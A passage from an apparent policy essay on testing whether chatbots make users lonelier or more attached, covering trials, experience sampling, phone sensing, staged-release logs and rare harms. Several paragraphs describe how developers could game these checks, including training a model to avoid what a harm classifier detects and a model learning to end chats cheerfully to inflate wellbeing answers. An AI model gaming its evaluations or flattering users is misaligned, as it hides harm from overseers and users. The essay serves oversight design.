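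A developer could game the trial by recruiting contented people who barely use chatbots, or by stopping before any harm had time to develop. A subtler way is to compare each new model only with the one before it. If each model makes people 0.05 SD lonelier than the last, every release could stay within a limit of 0.10 SD, yet after four releases users would be 0.20 SD lonelier. To prevent this drift, the developer could also test each new model against one old model kept as a permanent reference.

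### Experience sampling for early warnings

Asking participants short questions at random moments could help a developer decide whether to pause a trial or slow a release before the final questionnaires are in. If people assigned to a new model report more loneliness between chats in the second week than people assigned to the old one, the developer could find it hard to justify waiting another two weeks before acting.

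A bad early result can justify stopping a release, but a good one shouldn't be enough to approve it, because early benefits can shrink. In Kirk's trial, the warm versions' advantage in engagement was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth. The warm versions also improved people's mood after chats, but that benefit shrank over the month too.

Testing the data repeatedly during a study increases the risk of false alarms. If a team tests for significance each time another tenth of the participants finishes, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Medical researchers deal with this by requiring much stronger evidence at early checks, and AI developers could do the same.

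The timing of the questions is the easiest thing to manipulate. If the app asks people how they feel just after a chat, their answers will reflect the brief relief that De Freitas and colleagues found. A model could learn to end every conversation cheerfully. An outside team should choose the moments at random and send the questions from a separate app.

### Phone sensing for people who agree to it

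Phone sensors could help a company decide whether a new feature, such as a more natural voice, changes how people spend their time enough to justify a fuller trial. The company could pay for a standing panel of volunteers who share sensor data through a university, then randomly give half of them the feature early. In Ibrahim's trial, people reported less satisfying social interactions but no less time with others. With such a panel, researchers could have used sensor data to check the reported time instead of relying on memory.

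The feature can cause a false alarm by directly changing what is measured, as when a microphone counts the chatbot's voice as conversation. Location data are less prone to this problem, though someone who stays in one evening to try a new voice isn't necessarily withdrawing from friends.

Sensors produce thousands of possible measures, and a developer could report only those that didn't change. It could also choose a measure so weakly related to loneliness that even a real effect would be too small to detect. The panel's organisers should choose one or two measures of contact before the feature arrives, and show that they respond to known changes, like the start of a holiday. Phone data has predicted loneliness poorly so far, so a finding of no harm from sensors alone shouldn't be enough to approve a model for release.

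### Logs during a staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Usage logs could help the developer decide whether to expand the release, pause it or go back to the old model, because they are available within hours and include people who would never join a trial.

OpenAI already does something like this, but says its early live tests have wide error bars because bad replies are rare and the tests are relatively small. Larger tests would narrow the error bars. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, as OpenAI estimated in October 2025, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.20%. It would need about 110,000 users in each group. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so the two groups together would make up less than 0.03% of them.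 Classifier errors would increase the number of users needed, but OpenAI could still easily find enough.

The classifier can give a false alarm just because a new model writes more warmly. Running it on the users' messages alone would reduce this problem but may not eliminate it, because people also adapt to a chatbot's tone.

Measures based on logs are especially vulnerable to gaming because the developer controls the model, the classifier and the definition of harm. It could train the model to avoid whatever the classifier looks for, such as calling users "sweetie", and the model may then pass even if users are as attached as ever. OpenAI also reported a gap between its tests and live results for GPT-5.5 Instant, and said it would investigate. Outside auditors could run a second classifier, which the developer never sees, on a sample of logs inside the company's system.

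Independent researchers can also collect conversations themselves. For *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues built a browser extension that sends each exchange to a language model, by default one from a different company, and warns the user about problems such as flattery. In a two-week study of 45 people, nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but this didn't necessarily lead to a noticeable change in behaviour. A questionnaire alone would have made the warnings look more effective than they were. Researchers could use a similar extension to monitor a new model from the day of its release, but only among people who agreed to install it and used the model in a browser.

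A staged release already has most of what a randomised trial needs, as long as chance decides who gets the new model first, but it lacks a measure of people's lives. Developers could ask a random sample from both groups to complete a short loneliness scale after a month and, with their consent, link the answers to the logs. They would have to compare response rates between the two groups, because if people enjoyed the new model more, they might also be more willing to answer its maker's survey.

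### Harm too rare for an average

Even a well-run trial can miss a severe harm that affects very few people. If a model causes a severe crisis in one user in 1,000, there is a 57% chance that a trial of 565 people would include nobody affected. When no crises occur, the true rate is probably below roughly three divided by the number of participants, which here is about one in 190. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 participants, and at that rate a service with 800 million users could harm 80,000 of them.

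Trials also tend to be safer than real life. Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a button to report harm and end the session, and people pressed it only for technical faults. That result may not apply to ordinary use, because the participants came from the general population, chatted for ten minutes a day and knew that researchers were watching. Kirk and colleagues caution that vulnerable users may face explicit harm.

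Recruiting more heavy users and lonely people would make rare harm easier to find. But it would be wrong to give someone in crisis a version that researchers expect to make things worse, so most of the evidence has to be collected after release. Drug regulators face the same difficulty, and they collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. A similar system for chatbots could collect reports from users, families and clinicians, then check them against logs of what the model wrote, where people consent or the law allows.

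Such reports can show that a type of harm exists and what it looks like, so developers can add similar conversations to their pre-release tests. This is probably the best use of tests that score replies. The reports can't show how often chatbots cause that harm, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and some people would have had a crisis without the chatbot.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

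Ibrahim and colleagues ran their studies between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and GPT-6 Astra that September, with other models in between. A four-week trial might just fit between two releases if recruitment and analysis were quick. A year-long trial of one model would mostly measure the effects of a model people no longer use.

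One solution is to study behaviours that new models will share. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to rate how relationship-seeking 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 were, and placed the five settings from their own study on the same scale. The median 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, fairly close to 0.5, where attachment peaked. A developer could place a new model on that scale in an afternoon and make a first guess at its effects.

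The guess depends on two models with the same score affecting people in the same way. A newer model might be funnier, remember more or speak aloud, and the score might not reflect these differences. Repeating a small version of the trial every year or so, with a current model, would show whether the relationship between scores and effects on people still held.

Long trials can also compare policies instead of models. For a year, half of the volunteers could get each new default model as it came out, while the other half got the same models with instructions to be less warm and to disagree more readily. The difference in manner would remain as the models changed, so the result would still apply to the next release. If the warmer manner turned out to be harmful, developers would still have a commercial reason to keep it. When 500 people in another of Ibrahim's studies tried three versions of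 a chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.
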